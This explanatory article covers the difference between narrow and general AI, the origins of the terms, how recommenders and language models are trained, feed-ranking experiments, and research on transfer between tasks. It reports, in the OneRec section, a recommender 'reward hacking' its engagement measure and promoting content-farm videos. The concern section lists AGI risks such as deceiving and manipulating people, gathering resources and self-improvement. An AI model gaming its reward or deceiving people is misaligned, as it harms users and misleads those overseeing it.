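# Narrow AI, general AI and the concern about accelerating progress

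## What is the difference between narrow AI and general AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things for which people need thought, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or planning a route. Researchers classify it partly by how many kinds of task a single system can do. A streaming service uses a program to pick films its subscribers will probably watch. The chess engine Stockfish finds better moves than any grandmaster. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, and the company's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rates it above the most capable scientists at that task. None of these programs can do either of the other two jobs, but a person can learn all three. She would lose to Stockfish every time and would need years of biochemistry before she could do useful work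 on proteins, but what she learned on one job would help her with the next.

Stockfish, AlphaFold and the film recommender are narrow AI. Engineers build a narrow system for one task or one family of tasks, and its skill does not carry over to others. Researchers call it transfer when a system does better at one task because of what it learned on another. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building the most general systems, includes the lack of transfer in its definition of narrow AI. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, cannot use its skill in any similar game. Its successor AlphaZero plays Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), but *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) still classes it as narrow because it learned by playing itself more than five million times and did not generalise from one game to another.

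Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across most or all mental tasks, including learning new ones. IEEE's introductory page, *Artificial general intelligence*, describes the goal as a machine that learns new skills efficiently, copes with unfamiliar situations and applies knowledge across settings without retraining for each. Definitions differ on whether the machine must equal an average adult or an expert, and matching people on "most tasks" is a much lower bar than matching them on "all". *Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds no agreed definition, and adds that many of the proposed ones come from the companies that sell the models, which makes agreement less likely because each company's definition tends to follow what its own model does best.

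A general-purpose model learns from broad data and can do many tasks that its makers did not separately build it for. It need not have human-level ability, so a model can be general-purpose without being AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) defined superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the most capable people in almost every area, from original scientific work to sound judgement and dealing with others. Stockfish is not a superintelligence because it far surpasses the best humans only at chess.

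### How broad a system is, and how good

The breadth of a system's abilities is separate from its level at any one of them, though people often confuse the two. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more reliably than any person but does only arithmetic. An early chatbot could attempt almost anything a user typed but did much of it badly. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that many later writers build on, puts the two measures on separate axes. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance.

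They then placed real systems on the grid. In September 2023 the leading chatbots wrote short essays and simple code about as well as the middle of the range of skilled adults. On most other tasks, mathematics and factual accuracy among them, Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots roughly equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better. That put the chatbots in the "general" column on its lowest rung, with the label "Emerging AGI". The calculator went into the narrow column too, but at level zero, as a device that is not AI at all. AlphaGo earns the top rating for Go and, in the words of *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), "is not competent at anything else". The corners of the grid look like this:

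| | One task or family of tasks | A wide range of mental tasks |
|---|---|---|
| About the level of an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| Better than every person | Stockfish, AlphaZero, AlphaFold | Superintelligence, which nobody has built |

Progress in AI's skill at a particular task is poor evidence of progress in its breadth, and vice versa. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the best chess computer had overtaken the best human player, but no machine could do a wider range of tasks as a result. The chatbots of 2023 could do a much wider range of tasks than any earlier system, but they were worse than a calculator at long multiplication.

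Breadth also comes in degrees. Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI, concedes in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that the word "general" is a problem, because every real system, including a person, has limits and handles some kinds of problem better than others. It makes more sense to ask how general a system is and by what standard.

### Where the terms came from

Older writing often uses "weak AI" for narrow AI and "strong AI" for general AI. The philosopher John Searle, who introduced the terms, used them for two claims about computers rather than for breadth of ability. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) defines weak AI as the claim that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, useful for formulating and testing hypotheses. Strong AI is the claim that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" and literally understands things.

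Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories set in restaurants. If a man in a story orders a hamburger, is served a burned one and storms out without paying, the program can infer that he did not eat it. Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a book of English rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. With practice, his written replies would look like a native speaker's, but he would still understand no Chinese. He argued that a computer that manipulates symbols by rule doesn't understand them either.

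Whether an AI is general and whether it has a mind are separate questions. The program that enthusiasts credited with real understanding was very narrow, and by Searle's argument, a machine that could do every job might still have no mind. A lot of confusion about whether AI is "really" general comes from treating the two questions as one.

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper about future warfare, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used the term for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could take over almost any part of industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. He wrote that such systems might copy the brain's design but did not have to, and that they did not have to be conscious.

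Few people noticed. Some years later, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad, human-level abilities. Its working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial, so he emailed friends for ideas. Shane Legg, a former employee who would go on to co-found DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same idea, but Goertzel disliked the overlap with Searle's use of the term. He also thought the opposite term, "weak AI", was needlessly rude about programs like Deep Blue, which played chess well.

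Accounts of the dates differ slightly. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, puts his suggestion in 2001 and the book in 2007, while Goertzel remembers "2002 or so" and 2005. The book's definition dropped the comparison with the brain and instead required systems to solve complex problems in many contexts and learn to solve problems that were unknown when they were built. That emphasis on learning has lasted. The abstract of *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) also said that the field aimed to engineer general intelligence "in the short term", a bold aim to state at the time.

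### Neural networks, training and benchmarks

Most of the AI systems in the news are neural networks, which are very large calculations carried out by many small units loosely modeled on brain cells. Each unit receives some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight (an adjustable number that sets how much that input counts), adds up the results and passes on the total, usually after a simple adjustment such as replacing a negative total with zero. The units are arranged in layers, and the output of one layer is the input of the next. The network takes in a picture or a sentence as a list of numbers and produces another list, which software turns into a label, a chess move or a word.

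The weights determine what the network does, and nobody writes them by hand. They start out random, so the first outputs are nonsense, and training gradually improves them. For example, a single unit with a weight of 2 turns an input of 3 into 6. If the right answer is 9, training raises the weight slightly, say to 2.2, and the output moves to 6.6. After enough rounds, the weight settles near 3 and the answers come out right. Real training adjusts all the weights at once, working out whether raising or lowering each one would shrink the error, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. The trained result is a model, and its weights normally stay fixed until the developer trains it again.

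A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, is trained to predict text. Given a passage, it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure corrects its weights according to what actually came next. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes the result as a representation of the statistical regularities of language at scale. In 2020 researchers showed that a model of this type with 175 billion weights could perform a new task from a few examples in the user's request, with no further training. Developers usually add later rounds of training that reward helpful or correct answers.

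Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme, like an exam. Benchmark scores are easy to track over time, but if the questions and answers were in a model's training text, a high score may reflect memory. Burnell and colleagues therefore want tests that developers keep private, results that an outside party checks, and a large sample of people who take the same tests under the same conditions. They also warn that a model can give very different answers to the same question on different attempts, so a single run is weak evidence. A benchmark also covers only the tasks in it, which is a serious limitation when the question is how broad a model's abilities are.

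### Why today's chatbots fit neither box

Textbooks often state that all existing AI is narrow. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) says that every current system "undoubtedly" belongs in the narrow category, from Go computers and translation software to large language models such as GPT. This was a safe claim for most of the field's history, but it is now disputed, and the paper's own definitions help to explain why.

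The paper describes narrow AI as systems that developers design for a specific task area. It is hard to name the task area of a program that drafts a contract, finds a bug in a spreadsheet and explains a poem. The model is trained to predict text, but that doesn't make predicting text its only task, just as a person who learned everything from books can do more than read. The program doesn't fit the general category either, because the paper's version of general AI includes consciousness, motivation and emotions. Under that definition, any system without feelings counts as narrow, however much it can do. This mixes Searle's question about whether machines can have minds with the question of how wide a range of tasks they can do.

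Other researchers have drawn the line very differently. In a *Nature* comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes, "by reasonable standards" (quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daily Nous). *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system a mind is. *What General Intelligence Requires* makes the more limited argument that rising benchmark scores do not prove general intelligence, because the available benchmarks leave out much of what it requires.

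Much of this disagreement is about whether it matters how a system became broad. IEEE reports a recurring argument that current models are broad because they were trained on enormous amounts of data, and that they lack the reasoning needed to combine what they have learned to handle something new. On that view, a chatbot can discuss law and chemistry because it has seen a lot of both, which is different from being able to learn a third subject. Morris and colleagues would instead judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it works inside, though they also require that it be able to learn new tasks.

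Some writers place a category between narrow AI and AGI, which seems sensible. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column to the DeepMind grid, between narrow and general, for systems that handle diverse tasks across several domains. *Keep the Future Human* describes several levels of general-purpose systems between narrow AI and full AGI. Today's chatbots are not narrow in the way Stockfish is, since they do many things that nobody separately built them to do. Whether the best of them also count as AGI depends on the threshold and on evidence of how well they handle what is new to them.

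### The concern

One worry about general AI is that generality brings its own dangers. A chess engine that goes wrong loses a game, but a system that can do most of what people do with their minds can also do most of the harm people do with them, including kinds of harm its makers didn't foresee. Morris and colleagues list several risks that researchers associate with AGI, including systems that deceive and manipulate people, gather resources, displace people from key roles, or improve themselves recursively, meaning that AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same.

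The other part of the concern is that general AI is arriving faster than the reliable tests, methods of control, and laws needed to manage it. This fear is as old as the term. Gubrud wrote in 1997 that machines with human-level knowledge and reasoning could work as engineers on their own improvement, and that an accelerating pace of invention would widen the gaps between nations and upset military and economic balances. Nearly thirty years later, Burnell and colleagues are still trying to supply an accepted way to measure how close AGI is, and they say that policymakers struggle to write good rules without one.

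Concern about AGI and concern about the pace of progress don't always go together. Someone may think that AGI would be very dangerous but is many decades away, which would leave time to prepare. Someone else may doubt that AGI is possible at all and still worry that general-purpose models well short of it are spreading through offices, armies and laboratories before anyone has learned to test them properly.

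## How does a recommendation system work, and why can it do nothing else?

A recommendation system, or recommender, chooses a few items for each user from a collection too large for anyone to browse. Film services, shops and social networks all use recommenders. A streaming service's film recommender is a good example because the basic version needs no math harder than multiplication.

### From a viewing log to a ranked list

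Whenever a subscriber plays a film, the service logs the subscriber, the film and how much of it she watched. The service also keeps a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each user and each film. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them until a user's list and a film's list together predict what is in the log. Nobody decides what each number stands for, although one may end up high for comedies and low for war films.

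To score a film for a user, the system multiplies each number in her list by the matching number in the film's list and adds the results. Suppose each list has only two numbers and hers is (0.9, 0.2). Film A has (0.8, 0.1) and film B has (0.1, 0.9).

- Film A scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.
- Film B scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.27.

The system sorts the films by score and puts A at the top of her screen.

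If she watches A to the end, the right answer was 1, so 0.74 was too low. Retraining adjusts both lists slightly, say to (0.92, 0.20) for her and (0.82, 0.11) for the film, and the score rises to 0.78. Because the film's list has changed, other people's scores change too. A subscriber with the list (0.7, 0.5) goes from 0.61 to 0.63 for film A, although he did nothing. One person's viewing can therefore affect another's recommendations, and the system needs no information about the film's plot or cast.

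She never saw film B, so the log holds no evidence about whether she would have enjoyed it. A recommender's training data therefore depends on what the recommender showed earlier. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, describes this problem and states that a model that only imitates past viewing cannot do better than the older system that picked what people saw.

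### Asking it to translate a sentence

Suppose the subscriber wants the system to translate "good morning" into French. The system takes only a user and a film as input, so it can't accept a sentence. Its output is one score for each film in the catalogue, and no combination of scores is a French phrase. More training wouldn't help, because the log records only what people watched and contains no evidence that "bonjour" is a better answer than "bonsoir".

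An engineer could try to make a film recommendation system translate English into French. She could enter each English sentence as a "user" and each French sentence as a "film", then train the system to match pairs that a translator had approved. But it would have no list of numbers for any sentence outside the table, so it couldn't translate new sentences. She would also have to discard everything it had learned about films, since none of it would help with French.

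The film recommender is narrow because its inputs, its outputs and the signal that trains it all concern one task. The arithmetic doesn't explain the narrowness, since large language models use the same multiplying and adding.

### A large recommender in 2025

A real service such as Kuaishou has billions of videos to sort through. It receives more than 400,000 requests a second and has to answer each one in under half a second. No elaborate model can score every video in that time, so the company, like most large platforms, used a cascade, in which a fast, crude stage retrieves a set of candidates and slower, more accurate stages rank them. The engineers counted hundreds of competing goals across the stages, and more than half of the computing resources went to moving and storing data.

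YouTube's older retrieval model was little more than an enormous version of the film picker's table. The neural network made up only 0.4% of the model's adjustable numbers, and nearly all the rest were embeddings, according to *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025). Such a model is very good at memorising who watched what.

OneRec, Kuaishou's replacement, is a generative recommender. It produces the identity of the next video directly, where the film picker has to score the candidates one by one. It works in four steps:

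1. A separate model turns each video's caption, speech, on-screen text, cover and five sample frames into numbers, and software compresses those into three codes that run from coarse to fine. Similar videos share codes.
2. The main network takes in the user's age, gender and most recent 20 videos, up to 256 videos that she responded to strongly, and a compressed summary of a history that can reach 100,000 videos.
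3. The network predicts the three codes of a video she might want, one after another, much as a language model predicts the next word. Software then looks up the video that has those codes.
4. A second model, the reward model, estimates how likely she is to click, keep watching, like or comment. Training pushes the main network towards videos with high estimates.

*OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presented an early version of the system that raised watch time by 1.6%. For the later technical report, Kuaishou gave the system 5% of traffic for a week on two apps with 400 million daily users. Time spent in the app rose by 0.54% on the main app and 1.24% on the lighter one, and the company treats a change of 0.1% as significant. Kuaishou then expanded OneRec to about a quarter of all requests, at roughly a tenth of the old running cost. These are the company's own figures, and outsiders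 can't rerun the test. The gains also depended on using a reward model to select among the network's suggestions. Without that selection, time in the app barely changed, and likes and follows fell by 2% to 3%.

OneRec is built much like a language model, but it is still narrow. Its vocabulary consists of video codes, so its answer to any request, even one for a translation, would be a video. Its engineers listed its lack of a connection to language models and its weak reasoning as limitations. Kuaishou has kept working on the design. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to several objectives at once, and the theme of the *KUAISHOU Explorer LLM-Rec Challenge 2026* (2026) was recommenders that reason.

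### When the recommender starts life as a language model

The distinction is less clear in the YouTube system. He and colleagues began with a model from Google's Gemini 1.5 family, already trained on text, and added codes for YouTube videos to its vocabulary. They trained it further on an even mix of viewing histories and video descriptions to teach it to connect the codes with ordinary words. Finally, they trained it to predict the videos people clicked on next.

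To find out which parts of this recipe helped, they built four versions of the model. They then measured how often the video a person really chose the next day was among the model's first ten predictions:

| Starting weights | Without the extra training on YouTube data | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| From a language model | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Most of the improvement came from the YouTube data, but learning from text also helped, a small-scale case of transfer, since the test was only about picking videos. He and colleagues suspect that the benefit comes either from knowing language or from general practice with sequences, and they left the question for later work. In live tests, adding the new model's suggestions raised the click rate on panels of short videos by 4.96% and on panels of longer ones by 0.76%. YouTube now uses the model.

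After the second stage of training, the model could still write free text. The last stage rewards it only for picking videos, and YouTube uses it only for that, so calling the finished product narrow is reasonable. But its makers built it by specialising a general-purpose model, so knowing that a system is a recommender is no longer enough to judge what the underlying network can do.

### Clicks in place of what people value

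Every version so far learns from behaviour that a company can count, such as clicks, likes and minutes watched. These stand in for things users presumably care about, like whether they enjoyed the evening or learned anything, which the logs don't contain. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether the user would stay on a post for at least two minutes.

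Problems arise when the stand-in doesn't match the real goal. If 30 of every 100 people click one post and mostly regret it, while 20 click another and are glad they did, a system that ranks by clicks will put the first post on top. Retraining will then reinforce that ranking, because the first post does get more clicks. This happens without any bug in the software, because training rewarded the system for getting clicks.

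Kuaishou's engineers ran into the problem while testing OneRec. In one experiment they rewarded the network only for the predicted chance that a user would watch a video. With 32 candidates per request, its lead over the old system in watch time grew from 1.62% to 3.17%. The number of videos people watched, already 4.18% below the old system's, fell to 9.87% below it. That might mean people had settled into longer videos they liked, or that the system had found videos that are hard to leave. Watch time would rise either way. Another variant raised the reward by 5.61% but time in the app by only 0.04%. The engineers attributed this to "slight reward hacking", in which a system scores well by exploiting flaws in the measure.

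A broader reward that combined many signals did better, and both watch time and the number of videos rose. But without extra filtering, OneRec showed more material from "viral content farms", accounts that mostly repost clips of uneven quality. The engineers then reduced the reward for such videos, which cut their exposure by 9.59% and left watch time stable. People had to notice the problem themselves because the measured results looked good.

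### What experiments on feeds have found

Independent researchers have tested whether the same gap exists on social media, and whether it does harm. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter with 806 American users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person, and compared them with the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. The participants rated all the tweets, with the two sets mixed together.

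The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a rating from the average). They also expressed more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. Users said they wanted the algorithm's tweets very slightly more overall, by 0.06, but wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. This is fairly direct evidence that the political tweets people engage with differ from the ones they say they want. But the study covered a single point in time, and its sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

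Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the same tweets by what people said they wanted. The feeds became less angry and less partisan, but partisanship fell mainly because the feeds contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Survey answers are also an imperfect stand-in.

The first large experiments on whether such feeds change people found that they did not. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. People used the platforms less, but their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. Related tests, such as showing users fewer reshared posts or less content from like-minded sources, also found no detectable change in either.

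In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024, published in revised form in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed feeds more precisely. They recruited 1,256 users of X for ten days in the summer of 2024 and left everyone's feed alone for the first three. A language model then scored political posts for eight signs of hostility or contempt for democracy, such as support for partisan violence, and a browser extension moved the posts with these signs down the feed for some people and up for others. People who saw fewer of these posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift to about three years of the long-term change in Americans' feelings toward the opposing party. The margins of error nearly reach zero (0.15 to 4.06 degrees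 for the first group), so the true effect could be tiny. Moving the posts had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. It also made them 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching it off for people who already had it had no measurable effect. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appeared once it was off, which probably explains the difference. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off, as Meta's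 did, can therefore miss an effect of turning it on. However, the finding that switching the algorithm on changed opinions rests on only about 1,200 people, and neither switch affected party loyalty or hostility between the parties.

A system that ranks posts can't discuss the war in Ukraine, but this one seems to have changed what some people think about it. A system can reach many people even though being narrow limits what it can do by itself.

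The largest test of alternatives so far had more modest results. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, followed 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. A browser extension gave most of them one of five new rankings. One promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another added news from a range of credible outlets. Taken together, the new rankings reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. This could be due to chance, because the study had ten main outcomes and the result only just passes the usual statistical threshold. However, the estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction, as was Piccardi's result. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people scroll on their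 phones, so a platform that made the change everywhere might see a larger effect.

Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, which suggests that the platforms' own rankings are not always the best even for holding attention. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mostly under the rankings that added news or posts that went against political stereotypes. According to the Ranking Challenge post *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, several team members are now building open-source feeds for Bluesky and related apps so that users can choose such rankings themselves.

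## How do general-purpose models carry knowledge from one task to another?

Transfer from task A to task B is measured as the score on B after training on A minus the score on B without that training. For YouTube's recommender, prior training on text raised the score at picking videos by 0.04, but by only 0.01 when the model also had extra training on YouTube data.

The result therefore depends on how much the model also practices B directly. It can fall below zero, which researchers call negative transfer.

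A language model can accept almost any task as text and answer in text, whereas the film recommender could not take in a French sentence. The same weights handle all of these tasks, so when training adjusts them to improve the model's answers about chemistry, its answers about cooking also change slightly, for better or worse.

### From predicting words to doing new tasks

Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token across a vast collection of text. Consider this sentence:

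Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin walked on the Moon in July 1969, and ten more astronauts followed.

Predicting "were" requires grammar, because the verb has to agree with "astronauts" several words earlier, not with "1969" just before it. Predicting "Armstrong" after "Neil" requires knowing a historical fact, and predicting "twelve" requires arithmetic.

The model gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose a training sentence about how many people have walked on the Moon continues with "twelve", but the model gives "twelve" 5% and "eleven" 20%. Training adjusts the weights so that "twelve" gets a little more. Nobody labels the sentence as history or arithmetic. A change that improves the model's addition helps wherever a sum appears, whether in a recipe or an invoice, so one skill can serve many tasks. However, many books state that twelve people have walked on the Moon, so a model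 could also get this answer from memory rather than by arithmetic.

Training a model to predict the next word can produce reasoning as well as recall. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning can emerge when each state in the training data contains everything needed for the next step. In long division, for example, the remainder and the digits still to come are enough to continue. Where the next step is ambiguous, the models rely on pattern recognition instead.

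Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. In its most common form, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers token by token. These answers may come from people or a stronger model.

A user can also teach a model without changing its weights. If a request reads "Peru: Lima. Kenya: Nairobi. Japan:", the model will probably continue with "Tokyo", because a capital usually comes next in text that starts like this. Researchers call this in-context learning, or few-shot prompting when the request includes a few examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 made the method widely known in 2020. Before then, developers usually fine-tuned a separate copy of a model for each task. GPT-3 could attempt translation, trivia questions and simple sums with the same weights, and a few examples in the prompt usually improved its answers.

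In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task, software scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. This requires a way to check solutions but no example solutions, which is why developers favour math and programming. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) score a program by the share of requested checks it passes, so passing 3 out of 12 scores 0.25. A program that passes all 12 but breaks a feature that worked before scores 0.

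Finally, a model can use tools. A language model that is bad at long multiplication but good at Python can write a one-line program and read off the result. Its programming skill improves its arithmetic, although it is no better at multiplying without the program.

### How far training in math spreads

Math is a convenient subject for experiments on transfer, since software can check the answers and the training questions look nothing like most of the tests. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, took a 14-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and trained copies of it on the same math problems. One copy learned by imitating solutions that a larger model had written. Another learned by reinforcement, with only the correct final answers to check against. Their scores, in percent, included these:

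| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Questions about a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Both copies improved at math, science and planning. The copy trained by imitation got worse at code and much worse at following instructions. The copy trained by reinforcement improved on every test, though by less than one point at following instructions. Huan and colleagues saw a similar difference when they tested more than 20 published models. Most of the models that did well at math had not carried their gains over to other subjects, but those trained by reinforcement carried over more of them.

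Huan and colleagues also measure transfer with the Transferability Index, the average percentage gain on other tests divided by the average percentage gain on math. For the reinforcement copy, the four tests that need little reasoning rose by an average of 52% of their starting scores and the math tests by 176%, which gives an index of 29. The index should be read with caution because nearly nine-tenths of the 52% comes from the conversation test, which had a very low starting score. The other three tests rose by about 8% on average.

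They think this happens because imitation disturbs more of what the model had already learned. To check, they gave the model the same kinds of question before and after training and measured how far its internal numbers moved. On math, the average shift was 8.5 for reinforcement and 19.2 for imitation. On the tests that need little reasoning, one copy kept its scores and the other lost much of its ability, yet the shifts were almost equal (36.9 and 38.2), so the size of the shift can't be the whole explanation.

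In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the questions a model practises on separately from how its answers earn a reward, two things that most comparisons change together. They trained each copy of a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model on 5,000 questions. Practice on competition math raised the score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 58.5% to 82.9%. Practice on open-ended chat, with a reward model judging whole replies and no answer key, raised the math score from 71.6% to 79.2%, close to the 79.8% reached with math practice.

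Transfer to conversation was weaker. When another model compared each version's replies with a reference system's, the original model won 4.3% of comparisons, the math-trained copy 29.9% and the chat-trained copy 61.2%.

A few thousand math questions are unlikely to teach a model to program. The model may have had the ability since pretraining, with practice only making good answers more frequent. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that this accounts for much of the benefit of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. If it accounted for all of the benefit, the original model should catch up when given many attempts at each problem. Yin and colleagues tested this with 90 competition problems and up to 32 attempts at each, and the original model stayed behind throughout. That suggests practice adds something more, though 32 attempts is not many. But most of the gains on checkable tasks came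 within the first 1,000 questions, which fits better with practice bringing out abilities the model already had.

Imitation also did badly in this experiment. After a copy of the model learned from 5,000 worked math solutions, its score on the graduate-level science test fell from 43.4% to 10.1%. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the model probably often failed to finish or to give its answer in the expected format.

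Training a model to imitate worked solutions can improve its general reasoning, depending on the kind of solution. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, found that training on short math solutions did little for general reasoning, while long step-by-step solutions and reinforcement learning helped much more.

Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), training small models to choose the best of several candidate answers to math problems made them better at choosing among programs, but training them on programs helped little with math. The paper attributes the weaker results from code partly to unreliable marking, because a faulty program can pass a limited set of tests.

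Models can carry a way of working from one task to another. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) describes models trained to use a teacher's comments on math problems over several turns of conversation. After this training, their first answers to programming problems were no better, but they gained more from feedback on failed attempts.

Transfer between models can also look like transfer between tasks. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), student models practised on code or science questions under a stronger teacher model, and their math improved although they saw no math questions. The choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of subject. The teacher's own math skill had evidently come through in its guidance on other subjects, so the students' improvement in math came largely from the teacher rather than from practising code or science.

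### Training on code in a larger model

Mehta and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion weights, on 1,700 programming tasks. The model then improved on all six outside benchmarks they tested, none of which shared tasks with the training set, by between 4.7 and 20 percentage points. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real software projects, and from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, which asks for new features. On SWE-Marathon, a set of large builds that can run for hours, it completed 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1, although the training set contained no tasks of that length.

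The original model's failures on DeepSWE were mostly near misses, with the median failed attempt passing 86% of the tests for the new feature. Mehta and colleagues compared pairs of attempts and found that the trained model implemented the whole specification, tested against it, and kept track of what had to keep working. They conclude that it learned "a way of finishing work" more than new knowledge about programming. An earlier experiment by the same group is consistent with this. Practice on office tasks with no programming raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%.

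The researchers work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks, and they ran the trained model only once on each benchmark. The 5-out-of-20 result could easily shift by a task or two on another run. The evidence for the overall pattern is stronger, because the pooled gain held up on the benchmarks released after Surge had collected its training data.

### Games and robots in unfamiliar places

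When learning math helps a model write better code, knowledge has carried over only from one kind of text to another. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays 3D video games by watching the screen and operating a keyboard and mouse. Its developers fine-tuned a Gemini language model on recordings of people playing, added reinforcement learning, and kept some games out of training altogether.

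Minecraft was one of the held-out games. SIMA 1, the agent's predecessor, had learned its vocabulary entirely from notes on gameplay and managed only two types of Minecraft task, while SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories. The developers also tested people who played video games but had never tried the held-out ones. On their first attempts at a selection of tasks, these players succeeded about 19% of the time in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA, another held-out game. The developers think the agent's first attempts are approaching a newcomer's, but they warn against a close comparison because people tended to run out of time while the agent tended to explore badly.

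SIMA 2 followed instructions in French, German, Mandarin and emoji, although its gameplay training was entirely in English. It could combine the language skills it got from Gemini with the control skills it got from the games.

The company Physical Intelligence claims something similar for robots. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, trained one model on data from many robots, on videos of people, and on failed attempts as well as good ones. Labels told the model how fast and how well each attempt went, so it could learn from poor attempts without copying them. At run time, the user asks for a fast, high-quality attempt. In the company's own evaluations, the model followed instructions in kitchens it had never seen, and it folded a T-shirt on a robot with no laundry training, matching the first tries of expert human operators who controlled the same robot remotely.

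In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) trained a robot model on about 1,950 hours of human demonstrations for a competition with 100 simulated household tasks. For 14 of the tasks, they instead used GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, to control the robot as a coding agent with software tools for looking and moving. On a scale where 1 means that the robot met every goal, Astra, after some practice, averaged 0.639 on these 14 tasks. The trained robot model averaged 0.108, even though its training included demonstrations of the same tasks. The team had picked the 14 because Astra did better on them in trials, so the result doesn't show how the two models compare on the other 86.

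### Does language open the way to everything else?

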